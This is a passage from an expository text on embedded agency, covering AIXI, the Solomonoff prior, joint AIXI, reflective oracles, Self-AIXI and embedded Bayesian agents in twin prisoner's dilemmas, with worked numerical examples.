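
A reader may narrow the announced set C to a subset C′ and act on that. The equation requires C to contain exactly the chances that can result. The Knaster-Tarski theorem on ordered sets guarantees that a smallest such set exists. If the announcement does not affect the outcome, this set contains just one number, the ordinary forecast.

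Suppose the startup has a 40% chance of success if the oracle declines to answer. With Heitzig's formula for the founder's reaction, announcing 40% would lower the chance to 31%, and announcing 31% would lower it to 23%. If somebody kept asking for an updated forecast, it would fall towards 10%. If the oracle may report only intervals, and announcing an interval never has a more extreme effect than announcing some single number in it, the oracle's answer is the interval from 10% to 40%.

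In Heitzig's simulation, wide ranges unsettled the founder, which broke the second condition. Without the restriction to intervals, the smallest set then ran from 10% to about 26%, with scattered points up to 40%. It left out 80% and 90%, although announcing either would have made it true. A second rule, which includes every self-fulfilling number, gave a range of 10% to 90%. This range treats all possible futures alike but gives the founder very little information.

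The designers still have to choose between these rules, though they can do so before anyone asks a question. The founder will also react to whatever set the oracle announces, since Heitzig aims to remove the oracle's choice, not its influence. To find the set, the oracle must predict how people would react to many announcements it never makes. It sees an outcome only for the announcement it does make, so its training data can't directly correct its predictions about the others.

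## Why an agent inside its environment is hard to model

The remedies in the previous section treat a learner as something that sends out answers and receives scores. They leave out the computer it runs on, even though that computer is part of the world the learner is trying to predict and people can switch it off or reprogram it. Most theories of learning agents also leave it out. The best-known example is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000.

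### AIXI and the view from outside

AIXI is a mathematical definition, and nobody can run it. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so simple environments count for more. This weighting is called the Solomonoff prior. AIXI discards each program that would have produced different percepts from the ones it received, and plans with the rest. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its action at step k as

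$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where o and r are observations and rewards, m is the last step, and U is a computer that runs program q on the agent's actions. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would produce a given series of percepts. The rest of the formula averages over possible percepts and picks the best action at every step.

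Suppose only two programs fit the data so far, one of 20 bits and one of 23. The shorter one is $2^3$ = 8 times as likely. If it predicts a reward of 1 for pressing a button and the longer one predicts −4, the expected reward is 8/9 × 1 − 1/9 × 4, or about 0.44, so AIXI presses the button. If it then receives −4, it discards the shorter program.

The prior predicts very well. Let the error at each step be one minus the probability the prior gave to the bit that came next. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) restates the classical result that if a program of k bits generates the whole sequence, the errors add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. For a program of 1,000 bits, this limit is about 693 plus the constant, however long the sequence is.

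AIXI stands outside its environment in two ways. First, the world can't alter its policy, because the formula assumes that AIXI will choose the best action at every later step, whatever happens in between. Second, its own computation is not among its hypotheses, because those are all programs and AIXI is uncomputable. To choose an action, it would have to take account of every program, including those that run forever, and no program can do that.

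An agent of this kind can still foresee some dangers. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau points out that the agent can predict an anvil falling on its body. The anvil would destroy its sensors and limbs, which belong to the environment, so the agent would expect no more rewards. But it can't represent a lighter blow that leaves it running and changes how it chooses. Orseau considers the usual framework fairly safe as long as nothing can break, age, drug or otherwise disturb the agent's brain.

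Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on similar assumptions. *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents* (Miles, 2021) lists seven, including that nothing can destroy the agent or change its sensors. It also describes several small problems that violate these assumptions and on which standard methods fail to converge.

### Asking what another action would do

A decoupled agent treats its environment as a function. It puts in different actions, sees what would come out, and compares the results. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent inside its environment has no such function, because its action is one more fact about the world that contains it.

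Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $5. If it works out the value of the other choice by conditioning, it needs

$$P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{take \$10})=\frac{P(\text{outcome and take \$10})}{P(\text{take \$10})}=\frac00$$

which has no value. An agent that reasons by logical proof can do worse. Suppose it searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, and takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more. Imagine that it proves "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". It then takes the $5. This makes the second half of the statement true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The reasoning is circular, but by a result called Löb's theorem the circle is enough for such a proof to exist. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the agent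 always takes the $5 if it searches for long enough.

More experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent, like the tribe with the dawn ritual, never tries the alternative. Engineers could make the agent occasionally act at random, so that it can't be certain of its next action. But as the self-driving car company found, taking an action occasionally at random can have different results from taking it as a settled policy.

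### A world too large to hold

An agent inside the world is also smaller than the world. A computer with n bits of memory has $2^n$ possible states. The computer plus one bit outside it has $2^{n+1}$, so the computer can't have a separate state for each state of that tiny world. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an embedded agent can't store one accurate, detailed model of its environment, let alone all the possible models a Bayesian learner would compare.

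Some structures contain exact copies of themselves. In many fractals, a small corner repeats the whole figure, including a still smaller copy of that corner, without end. An agent could hold a perfect picture of its world in the same way only if it had infinitely many parts. An infinite set can pair off exactly with a part of itself, as the whole numbers do with the even numbers, but a finite set cannot.

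A better version of the objection is that a model can describe the world without copying every part of it. A short program can generate an enormous world, and programmers know how to write a program that contains a full description of its own code. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent might know the true laws of physics and the world's starting state. The correct hypothesis would then fit inside the agent.

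Even with a true compressed model, the agent couldn't work out everything that follows from it. If the agent tried to simulate all of tomorrow today, the simulation would have to include the agent running the simulation, which would contain another, and so on. Bayesian updating also requires knowing how probable each hypothesis made the latest observation. If the agent can't compute this for the true hypothesis, it doesn't know how much credit to give that hypothesis and may not learn from it. Demski and Garrabrant call this uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs *logical uncertainty*.

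*Realizability* means that the true process is among the hypotheses the learner considers. When it fails, a Bayesian learner is still guaranteed to predict nearly as well as its best hypothesis, but its beliefs may never settle. The guarantee applies to the learner's total loss, where the loss on each prediction is $\log_2(1/p)$ and $p$ is the probability given to what happened. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,000, the learner's total loss never exceeds that hypothesis's by more than $\log_2 1{,}000$, or about 10 bits.

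Suppose a learner watches flips of a fair coin but thinks that it lands heads either ⅓ or ⅔ of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of ⅔, and each tail halves them. After 10,000 flips, there is about an 85% chance that heads or tails is ahead by at least 20, which puts the odds at more than a million to one in favour of one hypothesis. But in an endless series, the lead keeps changing sides, so the learner keeps switching between being almost certain of one false hypothesis and almost certain of the other. Demski and Garrabrant add that estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causal structure can also be wrong.

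AIXI's predictions are guaranteed to compare well with those of every computable predictor, whether or not the world itself is computable. The known guarantees about its *actions* assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among those AIXI considers. Demski and Garrabrant say that nobody knows whether AIXI does well without this assumption. The assumption fails when the environment contains a second AIXI. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can at least approximate from below, which excludes any environment containing another AIXI.

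Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI succeeds by being much bigger than the world it learns about, so it can't explain how a smaller agent could succeed. They don't object to it because it is impossible to run. A theory of an idealised agent can still explain something useful about programs that people do run. Two lines of research try to do without AIXI's size advantage: infra-Bayesian agents, described earlier, and agents with reflective oracles, which the next section covers.

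### From a bounded program to bits on a tape

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, moved the agent into its environment in stages:

| Agent | What computes it | What the environment can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | An unlimited machine outside | Send percepts |
| Resource-bounded | A machine outside with limited time and memory | Send percepts |
| Space-embedded | An unlimited machine outside | Read and rewrite its code and memory |
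| Space-time-embedded | The environment itself | Anything it can do to its other parts |

The resource-bounded agent has a fixed number of computing steps for each action. If it hasn't decided in time, it takes a default action. With each action, it also chooses the program it will use for the next one, so it can improve its own code.

A space-embedded agent only proposes its next program. The environment then returns the program that the agent will run, which may be quite different from the proposal. No agent can therefore eventually do as well as every other agent in every environment. For any given agent, some environment reads its code, gives it a reward of 0 at every step, and gives all other agents a reward of 1.

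In the last stage, the agent is a block of bits on the environment's tape, and the environment's own rules compute whatever happens to them. Let $\pi_1$ be the block's initial contents, at most $\tilde l$ bits long, and $\pi_t$ the contents at time t. The best agent is the initial block with the highest value:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

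Here ρ is the probability that the environment turns the earlier contents into $\pi_t$, u is the utility, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to time t. The formula no longer includes actions, observations or time limits. The only choice left is which initial bits to write, and the programmers who make it are themselves part of the environment.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. Each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is a square of cells, and it earns a reward of 1 for every step that a pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. If the heart is a two-by-two block of cells that are on, it stays unchanged forever on an otherwise empty grid, so the block alone is an optimal agent even though it never learns anything. If small moving patterns called gliders keep arriving and can destroy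 the heart, the best initial square may need a way to detect and deflect them.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept that this model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Demski and Garrabrant object that using it means judging agents from the position of a superintelligent designer outside the world, whereas a real agent has to work out how to think from inside the world.

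Orseau had replied to similar criticism in the interview with MIRI, saying of the difficulty of using the framework, "don't blame the framework, blame the real world." The framework is general enough to describe a stone, Orseau said, but the real world is like that too. An AI system that can copy itself and spread over many machines may have no clear boundary.

That is a fair defence of the formula as a definition. It is less useful for understanding how an embedded agent learns, because everything the best block does depends on ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into ρ for our universe. They also sidestep self-reference, since their formula selects the block that does best, whether or not it reasons about itself.

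### One distribution for actions and percepts

Wyeth and Hutter's *joint AIXI* is a much smaller change to AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses take actions as input and predict only percepts. Joint AIXI applies a universal distribution, like Solomonoff's, to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if the same rules had generated both. The agent therefore treats each of its own actions as evidence about what those rules are, like the model that opened box 1 and became certain of a prize.

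Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on perhaps the simplest environment that responds to an agent. The action is 0 or 1, and the percept is a reward equal to the action. Yet there is an infinite sequence of actions along which the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct percept does not converge to 1.

*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) gives the proof. Some programs print a few bits and then stop, or run forever without printing more. The universal distribution therefore gives some probability to the sequence ending, so the probabilities it gives to 0 and 1 as the next bit add up to less than 1. An adversary can make the gap between this sum and 1 large.

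The adversary picks a number n and estimates the distribution by running more and more programs for longer and longer, so the estimates only rise. Whenever the estimate for one continuation of the string exceeds $2^{-n}$, the adversary adds the other bit. Each move rules out more than $2^{-n}$ of the probability, so the adversary eventually stops. After the last move, neither continuation has a probability above $2^{-n}$.

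The string itself is much more probable than that, because a short program can carry out the same procedure. The program needs only n as input, which takes about $2\log_2 n$ bits, so the string's probability is at least about $1/n^2$. With n = 20, the two continuations together have at most about 0.08% of the string's probability, up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on n. The rest comes from programs that print the string and then nothing more, including this short program, which waits forever for an estimate to rise.

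The adversary repeats this with larger and larger n and joins the strings together. Writing every bit twice turns the result into a history in which each percept copies the action before it. At infinitely many steps, joint AIXI assigns substantial probability to there being no next percept.

No program can generate this sequence of actions, because nobody can tell when the estimates have stopped rising. If one could, it could also add the copied percepts, and the k ln 2 bound would force the errors towards zero. An agent that chose its actions by coin toss would also avoid the failure, with probability 1, because Solomonoff's theorem covers sequences drawn from computable distributions.

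Joint AIXI has neither protection. It is uncomputable, so its hypotheses don't include the process that chooses its actions, and Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume the worst possible actions. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the damaging ones, so their theorem shows that a guarantee is missing, not that the agent fails.

A simple correction called *normalisation* restores much of what is missing. It divides the probability of each next bit by the sum of the probabilities of 0 and 1, which removes the possibility that the sequence ends. If the correct percept has a probability of 0.6, the wrong one 0.001 and the end of the sequence 0.399, the normalised probability of the correct percept is 0.6/0.601, or 99.8%. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised probability of the correct bit converges to 1 on all bits that follow a computable rule, whatever the other bits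 are. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised distribution therefore learns any deterministic computable environment that keeps producing percepts, regardless of the agent's actions.

The agent may learn slowly, though. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that even for copied bits, the normalised errors can add up to infinity while each one tends to zero. For example, if from step 10 onwards an agent gives probability 1/N to a rule breaking at step N, the probability it gives to the rule holding from step 10 through step N is 9/N. This is 1% at N = 900 and tends to zero. The agent expects the next percept to follow the rule, but is also sure that the rule will eventually break. With AIXI's original prior, which takes actions as given, the total error stays bounded.

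These difficulties support Hutter's decision to keep actions out of AIXI's hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter also mention a compromise that includes actions but judges each hypothesis only by how well it predicted the percepts. This compromise gives every series of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's prior does, up to a constant factor, so it learns the copying rule too. Whether normalisation is enough in environments with random outcomes remains an open question, although *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) proves a result of this kind for the agents in the next section. Joint AIXI is only partly inside its world, because it has beliefs about its own actions but nothing that happens can rewrite its policy.

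### Learning in a world that is always bigger

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) study how limited size affects learning in an agent computed by its environment. They start from the *big world hypothesis*, the idea that an agent may be too small to learn the best fixed solution and should keep adapting to whatever it currently faces. Earlier researchers imposed such limits by hand, for example by restricting an agent's memory, but here the agent is limited because it is part of the world.

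Their environment is a grid that can carry out any computation and in which each cell depends only on nearby cells, as in the Game of Life. Some cells serve as the agent's input x, some as its output y, and some as its internal state θ. The grid's ordinary rules make these cells behave like a learning program:

$$y=\pi(x;\theta),\qquad \theta'=u(x;\theta)$$

where π is the policy and u the learning rule. One step of the agent may take many steps of the grid.

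Lewandowski and colleagues prove that this agent is equivalent to an ordinary one facing a partly hidden environment if everything that can affect its internal state during a step passes through the input cells. The decoupled picture is then correct, even though the environment computes the agent. This condition is demanding. In the Game of Life, influences can travel one cell per step, so any of the 300 cells around a ten-by-ten square may affect it within five steps. The condition also rules out Orseau's concern, a blow to the head that changes the agent's memory without passing through its senses.

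The agent has finitely many internal states, so there are always patterns of behaviour that it can't produce. To connect this limit with learning, Lewandowski and colleagues define *interactivity*. If K is the length of the shortest program that prints a sequence, interactivity over the next T steps is

$$I_T=K(\text{future})-K(\text{future}\mid\text{past})$$

where both sequences record the agent's inputs and outputs. An agent that always outputs 0 in an unchanging world scores about zero, because its future is simple. One that outputs coin tosses also scores about zero, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. One that keeps repeating the same random pattern of 1,000 bits scores about 1,000. It also needs about 1,000 bits of memory, in line with the paper's theorem that the highest possible interactivity grows with the agent's capacity.

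A second theorem states that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. This is less general than it sounds, because the proof for the embedded automaton counts every change of internal state as learning. An agent that only keeps track of its place in a fixed pattern would therefore count as learning. The result also depends on the goal, since a thermostat in an immense world can do its job without learning anything. Lewandowski and colleagues propose that interactivity measures an agent's capacity for continual adaptation, but they describe this thesis as speculative.

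Nobody can compute K in general, so the experiments used prediction errors instead. A predictor forecasts the agent's future behaviour. One copy stays frozen while another keeps learning, and the agent's score over the next T steps is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\big(\delta^2_{\text{frozen},k}-\delta^2_{\text{learning},k}\big)$$

where δ is the prediction error. The agent does best by behaving in ways that the frozen copy can't predict but the learning copy can. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies make the same errors and the score is zero by definition.

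Lewandowski and colleagues ran experiments with no outside world, in which the agent's only input was its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. They compared two kinds of neural network as the policy. A linear network, whose layers only add and multiply by fixed weights, kept its score up by producing a slowly changing wave. A more typical network with nonlinear layers soon fell to a low score, and its actions had no predictable structure. Making the linear network deeper raised its score a lot, and making it wider raised it slightly.

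The networks had at most four layers, but training looked ten steps ahead, which made them behave like networks of 40 layers. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting instability may partly explain why the nonlinear network failed, so the comparison is weak evidence about which networks suit continual learning in general. It is better evidence that an agent can be the only source of change in its own data. Nothing else was present, but the predictor had to keep learning because the policy kept changing.

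## Agents that predict themselves along with the world

A Bayesian agent's predictions become correct if it gave the true process some probability from the start. In a world with other learners, this condition is circular. The true process includes what the others will do, which depends on what they expect the agent to do, which depends on what the agent believes. Some theorists have tried to build agents whose hypotheses include the agents themselves.

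### The grain-of-truth problem

Suppose each player in matching pennies starts with two hypotheses: that the other always shows heads, and that the other always shows tails. The matcher's best plan is then to copy the opponent's last move. But the opponent has no hypothesis that the matcher copies, so it gives the matcher's actual plan a probability of zero. If the opponent adds that hypothesis, its best plan now includes switching between heads and tails every round whenever the matcher seems to copy, because switching beats a copier. The matcher has no hypothesis that covers this new plan. If it adds one, its own best plan changes, and the opponent again has no hypothesis that covers it.

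The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a set of hypotheses that contains the best policies of the agents that use it. Adding policies one at a time never completes such a set.

Meulemans and colleagues explain what a solution would bring by recounting a 1993 result from the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who studied players who repeat the same game forever, see every move and know their own payoffs. Each player does what is best given its beliefs and gives some probability to what the others actually do. Then, for any small number ε, there is a round after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the players behave almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. They needn't start with the same beliefs. Each player's predictions become accurate as the game goes on, and a player who responds well to accurate predictions is close to playing an equilibrium.

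The theorem assumes that the grain of truth condition holds and that the players know their payoffs. Players who have to learn their rewards from experience may never correct false beliefs about actions they don't try.

### Reflective oracles

AIXI considers only programs as hypotheses, and it isn't a program itself, so its hypotheses can't include other AIXIs. Theorists often study such cases by giving programs access to an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer alone. An ordinary oracle doesn't solve the problem, because no program with access to it can compute a predictor that considers every such program. Computing that predictor requires a stronger oracle, and the same problem recurs with each stronger oracle.

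Benya Fallenstein and colleagues found a solution in 2015. Their *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. Given a program T, a history h and a number p, it determines whether T outputs 1 after h with a probability greater than p.

A reflective oracle avoids contradiction by answering some questions at random. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 exceeds ½, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would output 1, so either answer would be wrong. The oracle instead tosses a fair coin to choose its answer. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, which is neither above nor below the threshold, so neither answer is false. The traveller in Death in Damascus avoided a similar problem by choosing a city at random.

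In general, the oracle must assign each program and history a value q with

$$P(T\text{ outputs }1)\;\le\; q\;\le\;1-P(T\text{ outputs }0)$$

A reflective oracle takes a program and a probability p, and compares p with a number q that it assigns to the program. It answers yes if p is below q and no if p is above q, and may answer at random if they are equal. For a program that always produces an answer, q is its probability of outputting 1. An agent can estimate q by repeated halving. It asks about ½, then about ¼ or ¾ depending on the first answer, and after ten questions it knows q to within about a thousandth.

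An AIXI-like agent that uses a reflective oracle can predict every program with access to the oracle. The agent is itself such a program, so it can also predict other agents like it. This solves the grain-of-truth problem for agents that are separate from their environment.

If a program outputs 1 half the time, outputs 0 a fifth of the time and runs forever without an answer the remaining 30%, the oracle may set q, the probability of a 1, anywhere from 50% to 80%. To avoid this arbitrary choice, Meulemans and colleagues construct an alternative that answers questions about the agent's own predictor and leaves out the missing probability. It requires all agents to share one prior and limits how many questions they may ask per action, so they can't plan over an infinite future.

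Both constructions are mathematical objects, but at least one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that gets arbitrarily close to the oracle's answers. Nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. Wyeth and Hutter see a practical hint in this result, because it yields an algorithm for the agent that can be stopped at any time and gets better the longer it runs. The hint is weak because there is no known rule for how long the algorithm needs to run.

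### Learning a rule that covers only part of the data

An agent's history mixes percepts with actions, and the actions may not follow a simple rule even if the percepts do. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail on such a mixture even when each percept copies the action before it. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* shows that a predictor ξ with a reflective oracle doesn't have this problem.

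The proof builds a hypothesis ν that follows the rule wherever the rule applies and borrows ξ's own forecast everywhere else. Ordinary Solomonoff induction has no such hypothesis, because its forecasts are too hard to compute for the programs it considers. With a reflective oracle, ν is on the list. If the rule takes K bits to describe, ξ gives every history at least $2^{-(K+C)}$ times the probability that ν gives it, where C is a constant. On the bits outside the rule, ν and ξ agree and cancel. On the bits that follow the rule, ν gives the correct bit a probability of 1, so

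$$\prod_{\text{rule bits}}\xi(\text{correct bit})\;\ge\;2^{-(K+C)}\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad\sum_{\text{rule bits}}\big(1-\xi(\text{correct bit})\big)\;\le\;(K+C)\ln 2$$

If K + C is 100, the errors on the copied percepts add up to at most 69, whatever the actions are. Normalised Solomonoff induction without an oracle has no such limit.

The result extends to rules that give only probabilities, or limits on probabilities. Suppose a rule correctly puts the chance of a reward between 20% and 40%. For the same K + C, the expected number of times the forecast misses that range by more than 10 percentage points is at most about 3,500, even in an endless history.

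### An agent that learns its own policy

Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023. It learns from its past actions to predict what it will do, whereas AIXI assumes its later choices will be perfect. At each step, Self-AIXI takes the action that looks best if it behaves as predicted afterwards. This plans only one step ahead, but the agent soon learns to predict that it will plan this way. Adding one step of planning to those predictions then amounts to planning two steps ahead, and the effective horizon keeps growing.

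Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI under certain assumptions. One is that the agent's actual policy is among its hypotheses, which reflective oracles can ensure. Another is roughly that an unusual action doesn't lead to situations where the agent's predicted behaviour is much further from optimal. They conjectured that all reasonable sets of hypotheses satisfy this second assumption, but Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture. With a suitably chosen Solomonoff prior, an agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead may never reach the best policy, even in a computable environment. An agent whose planning depth grows over time avoids this problem.

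Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove that Self-AIXI becomes nearly optimal without the disputed assumption. The most likely reason for the difference is random exploration, since they point out that no deterministic agent can become nearly optimal in every environment. Their paper is mainly about an agent that has no model of its environment and predicts its total future reward directly. This agent also faces the grain-of-truth problem, because that reward depends on its own later choices.

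### Beliefs about whole universes

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two. They call an agent together with its environment a *universe*. A universe λ gives the probability λ(a | h) of each action and the probability λ(e | h, a) of each percept.

Their *embedded Bayesian agent* starts with a weight w for each universe and predicts with the weighted average ρ. It updates the weights twice per step, after its own action and after the percept:

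$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)},\qquad w(\lambda\mid h,a,e)=w(\lambda\mid h,a)\,\frac{\lambda(e\mid h,a)}{\rho(e\mid h,a)}$$

An ordinary Bayesian agent makes only the second update. Suppose a video site and its rival each show football or a film, and the site's recommender considers two universes equally likely. In one, both sites run a program that picks football 90% of the time. In the other, their program picks it 10% of the time. When the recommender picks football, the first universe becomes nine times as likely as the second, so the chance that the rival also shows football is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Without the first update, which treats the recommender's own choice as evidence, the chance would be 50%. One site's choice doesn't affect the other's in either universe.

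The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward when percepts follow ρ(e | h, a). Meulemans and colleagues call this an *embedded best response*. Every action must have a positive probability under ρ, a condition they call a *grain of uncertainty*. Without it, an agent certain of its next action would have to divide by zero to evaluate any other action, as in the example with the two banknotes.

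If the prior gives some weight to the true universe, the agent's predictions of its percepts and its own actions converge to the truth. But the true universe contains the agent's policy, which depends on the prior, so a different prior would change the true universe. Reflective oracles also resolve this circularity. Meulemans and colleagues prove that universes containing one or more of these agents are among the agents' own hypotheses, provided that a program with access to the oracle can simulate the rest of the universe.

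### Playing against a copy

Updating on one's own action matters most when another agent is similar. In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. With the payoffs used earlier, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If the twin makes the same choice as the agent with probability p, the expected payoffs given each choice are

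$$V(\text{cooperate})=3p,\qquad V(\text{defect})=p+5(1-p)=5-4p$$

Cooperation has the higher value if 3p > 5 − 4p, which is when p exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

| Chance that the twin matches | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 71.4% | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 90% | 2.70 | 1.40 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

An exact copy always makes the same choice as the agent, so the agent cooperates. This follows *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action the agent would most like to learn it had taken.

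*Causal decision theory* recommends the action with the best effects. Its defenders reject this calculation because the agent's choice has no effect on the twin, which is choosing in another room. If the twin cooperates with probability c, cooperating earns 3c on average and defecting earns 5c + (1 − c) = 1 + 4c, so defecting is better by 1 + c whatever c is. On this view, an agent that cooperates gives up reward to get good news about something it can't change.

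The evidential reply is that c is 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it defects. The causal argument compares outcomes in which identical programs behave differently, and these never occur. Two agents that reason evidentially earn 3 each, and two that reason causally earn 1 each.

A causal theorist can grant this and still insist that each cooperator would have earned 5 by defecting. The two sides then disagree about whether "would have" should hold the twin's choice fixed, and the payoffs don't determine the answer. They disagree only when one of the copies is making the choice. An engineer who picks a single program for both players causes both actions, so a program that cooperates is the better choice under both theories.

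Meulemans and colleagues use the evidential rule because it opens new routes to cooperation and because current language models estimate conditional probabilities, from which it is hard to work out the effects of interventions. These are good reasons to study the rule, but they don't show that following it is rational.

### Finding out that the other player is a copy

In practice, an agent would rarely have proof that it faced a copy. Meulemans and colleagues show how two copies can discover that they are copies by playing each other. In a simplified version, each agent cares only about the current round, starts with a 1% belief that the other player is a copy, and expects an unrelated player to match its move half the time. Each match doubles the odds that the other player is a copy. The agent expects a match with a chance above 5/7 once its belief in a copy exceeds 3/7.

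Both agents defect at first, so their actions match. After six rounds, each agent's odds that the other is a copy are 64 to 99, still too low for them to cooperate. After seven, the odds are 128 to 99, a probability of 56%, so the chance of a match is 78%. Both agents cooperate in the eighth round and keep doing so, since every further match strengthens their belief.

This depends heavily on the agent's prior. If the agent thinks that 10% of unrelated players always defect, a record of mutual defection can raise the odds that it is playing a copy of itself by at most a factor of ten. An agent that starts with a 1% belief that it is playing a copy therefore never gets above about 9%, and the copies defect forever.

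Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior favouring simple universes should help, because a universe with two copies of an agent takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, the universe with two copies gets about $2^{1000}$ times the weight of any particular universe with a different partner of the same length. But there are up to $2^{1000}$ such partners, and their weights add up. The initial belief in a copy therefore depends mostly on how many bits it takes to specify "the same agent again". If it takes ten, the belief starts at roughly one in a thousand.

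### What groups of embedded agents converge to

Ordinary equilibrium concepts don't allow a player to treat its own move as evidence about the others' moves, so Meulemans and colleagues define new ones. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent plays an embedded best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict everything that happens. Beliefs about actions that nobody takes may be wrong, as in a self-confirming equilibrium. An *embedded equilibrium* also requires the agents to agree on how the others would behave if one of them acted differently.

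The main convergence results all assume a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty:

| Setting | Further assumption | Behaviour in the long run is close to |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated game with visible moves and known payoffs | None | A subjective embedded equilibrium |
| The same | All agents have the same beliefs | An embedded equilibrium |
| The same | Each agent's beliefs about itself and about the others are independent | A Nash equilibrium |
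| General environment | None | A subjective embedded equilibrium in which agents' private histories may be correlated |

Convergence to a subjective embedded equilibrium doesn't mean that the agents do well. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in a general environment, any set of deterministic policies is such an equilibrium for some choice of beliefs. For example, an agent may keep its current policy because it is convinced that every departure from it would be catastrophic.

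In general environments, the new concept also stops being distinctive. An ordinary Bayesian agent can consider the hypothesis that its environment copies whatever it does. When the agent plays against a twin, this hypothesis fits the record perfectly, and the agent cooperates because it thinks its choice *causes* the twin's. That belief is false, but it leads to the same moves as the embedded agent's reasoning.

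Even in the twin dilemma, the case for cooperation depends on beliefs that observation may not settle. If two agents have always cooperated, their record doesn't show what would happen if one defected. Suppose each agent defects by mistake in 1% of rounds. If the mistakes always coincide, a defector meets another defector and earns 1. If the mistakes are independent, a defector meets a cooperator 99% of the time and earns 4.96 on average. As mistakes become rarer, both cases approach the same record of unbroken cooperation, but cooperating is the best response only if the mistakes coincide. An embedded equilibrium handles this by assuming that the agents are given the right account of how they are related.

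### When an agent's own action is sound evidence

An embedded agent deliberately treats its own action as evidence. The model with the prize and the frog did this by mistake, since nothing connected its choice with the prize's location. With twins, however, the same program produces both choices. An agent's action is sound evidence about some other fact if a common cause influenced both and the agent's hypotheses describe that influence correctly.

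The model with the boxes went wrong because all its hypotheses described an informed player. Suppose we add the hypothesis that the player knows nothing and picks at random, and give it a probability of 10%. On the first turn, the model gives finding the prize a probability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × ½ = 95%, which is still far too high. But an informed player never finds a frog, so the first frog rules out every hypothesis but the new one. From then on, the model correctly puts the chance of a prize at 50%. It still conditions on its own actions, but this no longer distorts its predictions. Giving the true hypothesis some initial probability, called a grain of truth, lets the agent learn what kind of agent it is, though it can make serious mistakes in the meantime.

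Joint AIXI has no such protection, because none of its hypotheses describes how it chooses its actions. Wyeth and Hutter regard an AIXI with a reflective oracle as a neat solution to this problem, because such an agent has no reason to treat its own actions as if an adversary had picked them.

Random exploration can break the link between an action and what it is evidence for. Suppose two twins run the same program and intend to cooperate in every round, but each tosses its own coin to choose its action 10% of the time. Each then defects in 5% of rounds, and in those rounds the other still cooperates 95% of the time. A learner that averages its past payoffs finds that defecting earned 4.80 and cooperating 2.85. Both twins therefore conclude that they should defect, and they end up earning little more than 1 per round. The averages are correct for defections caused by a coin, but a deliberate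 change of policy comes from the shared program, so both twins make it. To use such a record properly, an agent would have to track whether each of its actions came from the coin or the program.

### Models of the environment, the agent and both together

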